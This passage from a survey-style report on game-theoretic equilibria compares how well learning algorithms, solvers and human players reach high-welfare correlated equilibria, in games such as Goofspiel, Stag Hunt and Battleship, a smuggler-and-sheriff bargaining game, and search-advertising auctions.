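In one Goofspiel game, Celli and colleagues also let the players randomise independently, each using her own average strategy. Both the error and the welfare were worse than with correlated play.

The table gives welfare as a share of the best. "Sampled play" is a simpler version in which each player draws one plan per round. The letters stand for different rules for handling ties in Goofspiel.

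| Game | Decision points | Joint play | Sampled play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 2 players, rule A | 4,856 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| Goofspiel, 2 players, rules DA, DH and AL | 4,856 | 0.976 each | 0.918 to 0.919 |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, rule A | 98,508 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, rule DA | 98,508 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, rule DH | 98,508 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, rule AL | 98,508 | 0.730 | 0.692 |
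| Random, 3 players, depth 12 | 3,071 | 0.897 | 0.907 |
| Random, 3 players, depth 15 | 24,542 | 0.931 | 0.924 |

The learners came close to the best welfare in eight of the ten kinds of game, but in three-player Goofspiel under rule AL they fell more than a quarter short of it, so Celli and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the welfare as always nearly optimal. The high scores are hard to interpret without the welfare of the worst CCE, which would show how low the welfare could have been. They also do not explain in the main text how they found the best welfare in these games, where column generation had not finished after 24 hours.

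The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an inverse-polynomial fraction of the best CCE's welfare in tree-form games with three or more players. The proof uses games built from logical puzzles, and none of the test games is built that way.

### Small games with a bad equilibrium

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries this alone gets little, while hunting hare is safe. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and the stag equilibrium has higher welfare. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* ran four standard learning rules on this game for up to 10,000 rounds, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. All four converged to the hare equilibrium. The paper's own solver, which also counts gains from joint deviations, reached the stag equilibrium.

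In the Stag Hunt, the better equilibrium has the highest welfare of any joint action. The exploitability–welfare curve is therefore flat, because allowing a larger error does not raise the maximum welfare. The learners' welfare loss comes entirely from reaching a worse equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners reached a welfare of 0.4, the most that any exact coarse correlated equilibrium can achieve. The solver reached 1.0 because it allowed an error of 0.1.

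The paper also generated random games and measured the largest average gain that any group of players could get by deviating together. This gain was much larger under the learners' play than under the best CCE. Because the group can include all players, the welfare shortfall per player is at most this gain. The shortfall may be much smaller, so the result is only indirect evidence about welfare.

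### Solvers that aim for the best equilibrium

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) studied a version of correlated equilibrium for tree-form games. The mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches that decision, and a player who disobeys gets no further recommendations. Players know less when they decide whether to obey than they would in an ordinary correlated equilibrium (CE), so every CE is also an equilibrium of this kind, and the best welfare among these equilibria is at least $w^*$.

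One of their test games is a small version of Battleship. Each player hides one ship on a board of three squares, and the players take turns firing, with two shots each. A player gains 1 for sinking a ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk, so every sunk ship lowers welfare by 1. In the best Nash equilibrium, both ships survive with probability 1/9 and welfare is −8/9. With a mediator, they survive with probability 5/18 and welfare is −13/18. The mediator mostly tells players to fire at squares where they will miss. If a player fires at a different square and still misses, the mediator can tell the opponent where that player's ship is.

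In the other game, a smuggler loads illegal items and offers the sheriff a bribe not to inspect the cargo. Only the last round of bargaining affects payoffs. The table shows the welfare of the best equilibrium.

| Most items the smuggler can load | 1 round of bargaining | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 9.08 | 10.00 |

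With room for five items, a smuggler would load more than the two the mediator recommended, so the sheriff has to inspect more often and both end up worse off. Extra rounds solve the problem because the mediator can use the early bribes as a passcode. A smuggler who loaded too many items does not know the right bribes, and the sheriff inspects anyone who offers the wrong ones.

To compute such equilibria, Farina and colleagues used a gradient method with no known bound on its convergence, so they tested it against a linear program solved with Gurobi, a commercial solver. On a Battleship game with 3.9 million variables, the gradient method brought all constraint violations below 0.001 in 52 seconds. Gurobi took 3 minutes 24 seconds, but was faster at higher precision. With 111 million variables, Gurobi ran out of memory, and the gradient method took about an hour per step and had not reached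 the target after six hours.

Zhang and colleagues tested their learning method, in which a mediator plays against a deviator, on 23 games with up to 1.4 million nodes and five kinds of equilibrium, for 115 tests in all. The target was the best equilibrium, to within 1 percent of the game's payoff range, so a test could fail only by taking too long. The linear program did not finish within an hour in 38 tests. Learning did not finish in 16, all among those 38. The comparison somewhat favours learning, because its reported time is the fastest of several settings.

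In a two-round auction, the mediator maximised the seller's revenue instead of welfare, with a fixed multiplier of $\lambda = 25$ on the deviation gains. The theorem bounds the sum of the two sides' average regrets by a quantity of order $\lambda/\sqrt T$, which is 0.25 after 10,000 rounds if we ignore constants. The measured sum was about 0.0004.

Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to play the two sides. The version with a large multiplier failed. Training on the threshold game, whose payoffs stay between −2 and 2, reproduced the exact result with a small error. In a four-round auction too large for exact methods, the same training found a mechanism with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction raised more than 1.

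### Random games and a road network

Kiremitci and Sayin tested their one-bit messages on one random game with seven players and three actions each. The game has three pure Nash equilibria with different welfare, so the players could have settled on a bad one. Averaged over 50 runs, welfare approached the level of the best of these equilibria, even when links between players failed at random. This took up to 250 million rounds. A computer that knew the payoffs could find the same equilibrium with about 31,000 comparisons, by checking each player's two alternative actions at all 2,187 joint actions.

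The game also suits a rule that requires a pure equilibrium. In a random game of this size, each joint action is a pure equilibrium with probability $(1/3)^7=1/2187$, so such games have one pure equilibrium on average, and many have none.

Li and colleagues tested their closed-form solution on 1,000 random games with two or three players and up to ten actions each. They compared the measured gain from deviating with their theoretical bound, which no distribution can violate. They did not report welfare.

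Random games are also an easy test because, when there are many actions, the joint action with the highest welfare, which the formula favours, usually gives every player a high payoff. No player gains much by leaving it, whereas a driver at (yield, yield) in Chicken does.

For three players with three actions each, the formula took 0.004 seconds and a linear program took 1.87 seconds. The linear program has only 27 unknowns, so most of its time was probably set-up.

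*Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (Fang, Deshwal and Yu, 2025) considers a coordinator, such as a routing app, that does not know the players' costs. The coordinator proposes a distribution over a few joint actions, asks the players how much each could save by deviating, and adjusts the probabilities. In the tests, two or four players each sent traffic across a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 links. The coordinator chose among 10 joint actions for two players and 15 for four.

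The players' regrets fell within relatively few queries. With four players, joint actions chosen to be as different as possible gave regrets about a tenth as large as those from randomly chosen joint actions. Fang and colleagues give no bound on the error and report neither total travel cost nor a comparison with a Nash equilibrium, so the test does not show whether coordination helped drivers.

Low regret of this kind gives only a CCE when each player's cost is convex in her own action, although they also claim that it gives a CE. Rock-paper-scissors with a common random recommendation is a counterexample, since its payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy and the convexity condition therefore holds.

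| Study | Equilibrium error | Welfare | Could low welfare have shown up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celli and colleagues | 0.05 to 5 percent of the payoff range | 73 to 100 percent of the best | Yes, and it did in one game |
| *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* | Near 0 for the learners | Learners reached the worse Stag Hunt equilibrium | Yes, and it did |
| Farina and colleagues | Violations up to 0.001 | Above the best Nash equilibrium in Battleship | No, they computed the best equilibrium |
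| Zhang and colleagues | 1 percent of the payoff range | Within 1 percent of the payoff range of the best | Only as a failure to finish |
| Kiremitci and Sayin | Tolerance of 0.00001 | Close to the best pure equilibrium | Yes, but they tried only one game |
| Li and colleagues | Below a bound that always holds | Not reported | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Falling regret, no bound | Not reported | No |

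### Do people follow recommendations?

A mediator can raise welfare only if people follow its recommendations. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), people played Chicken with private recommendations from a third party. They knew the distribution from which the recommendations were drawn, and it differed between treatments. The examples below use the Chicken payoffs from earlier in the report.

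- Good recommendations came from a CE that pays more than any even-handed mixture of Nash equilibria, like Aumann's even split over the three crash-free cells.
- Bad recommendations came from a CE that pays less than the Nash equilibria, like the one with welfare 7.2.
- Nash recommendations mixed the pure equilibria, like a coin toss over who yields.
- Very good recommendations promised high payoffs but were not an equilibrium, like telling both drivers to yield most of the time.

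Duffy and Feltovich report that people typically followed recommendations if and only if the recommendations came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. That players rejected bad recommendations suggests they were not just trying to please the experimenter. Without recommendations, they played very close to the mixed Nash equilibrium, whereas gradient ascent almost always ends at a pure one.

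In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), Cason and Sharma recommended moves to people playing a hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken. The recommendations formed a CE with payoffs that no mixture of Nash equilibria can reach. People were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations, but they followed them when their opponents were robots that always obeyed. They still did so when other people received the robots' earnings, so concern for others' payoffs was not the obstacle. Cason and Sharma conclude that people did not trust each other to follow the recommendations.

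In the Chicken example, even a slight doubt that the other driver will follow his recommendation can lead a driver to disobey hers. In the best CE, with welfare 10.5, a driver told to yield believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, which makes her exactly indifferent between yielding and daring. If she expects him to yield whenever he hears "yield", and thinks there is any chance that he will also yield after hearing "dare", she does better by daring.

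In Aumann's even split, the same driver starts from a probability of 1/2 that the other was told to yield, and she obeys as long as she thinks he yields at most a third of the time when told to go straight. This safety margin lowers welfare by only 0.5, so a mediator advising people may do better by aiming slightly below $w^*$.

These experiments test whether people obey a mediator, which is an assumption of the welfare proofs that use a second optimisation. They do not test whether people's own learning leads to an equilibrium. The published summaries also do not show how large a gain people will give up to obey, because the very good recommendations were not designed as equilibria with a small, fixed error. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim studied whether people can learn to use a mediator's signals in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate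 but prefer different outcomes. They point out that correlation adds better equilibria but also makes it harder to agree on one.

### Bidders in search advertising

Markets show whether experienced players keep their regret low when nobody tells them what to do. The difficulty is that regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which outsiders cannot see. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) solve this in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* by working backwards from the bids. Suppose that switching to a fixed bid $b$ would have changed an advertiser's average clicks by $\Delta P(b)$ and her average payment by $\Delta C(b)$. If a click is worth $v$ to her, her average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when

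$$v\,\Delta P(b)\le\Delta C(b)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every bid } b.$$

These inequalities are linear in $v$ and $\varepsilon$, so the pairs that fit the data form a convex set.

For example, suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for \$12 more, and a lower bid would have cost her 10 clicks and saved \$5. She has no regret if a click is worth between \$0.50 and \$1.20. If the extra 10 clicks would have cost only \$4, she has some regret whatever a click is worth. The best fit is the value with the least regret, \$0.45 a click, which leaves a regret of \$0.50 a day.

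Nekipelov and his co-authors applied the method to data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. They assumed that bidders learn, which is weaker than the usual assumption that every bid is a best reply to the others. The method chooses the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret, so it gives a lower bound on her true regret.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) tested a method that estimates players' values from their bids by assuming they have low regret. Nisan and Noti ran an advertising auction in the laboratory and set the players' values themselves, so they could check the estimates against the true values. The estimates were at least as accurate as those that assume equilibrium. But only players with high values kept their regret low, and players with low values bid far too much.

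Noti and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, returned to Microsoft's auctions and compared how well different models predict later bids. Models of no-regret learners predicted better than models in which bidders always play a best reply. The no-regret models also matched standard machine-learning forecasts in stable conditions and beat them when market conditions changed between the training and test periods. This supports low regret as a description of how advertisers respond to change, although a no-regret model's accurate predictions do not prove that the bidders have no regret.

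Low regret in a market implies that average play is close to a CCE, which guarantees only roughly the welfare of the worst CCE. *Welfare Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2017) improves on this by using observed bids to bound the welfare loss, without first estimating what clicks are worth to advertisers. On search-advertising data, its bounds were much better than the worst-case price of anarchy. The paper measures efficiency against the best possible allocation of advertising slots, not against the best CE.
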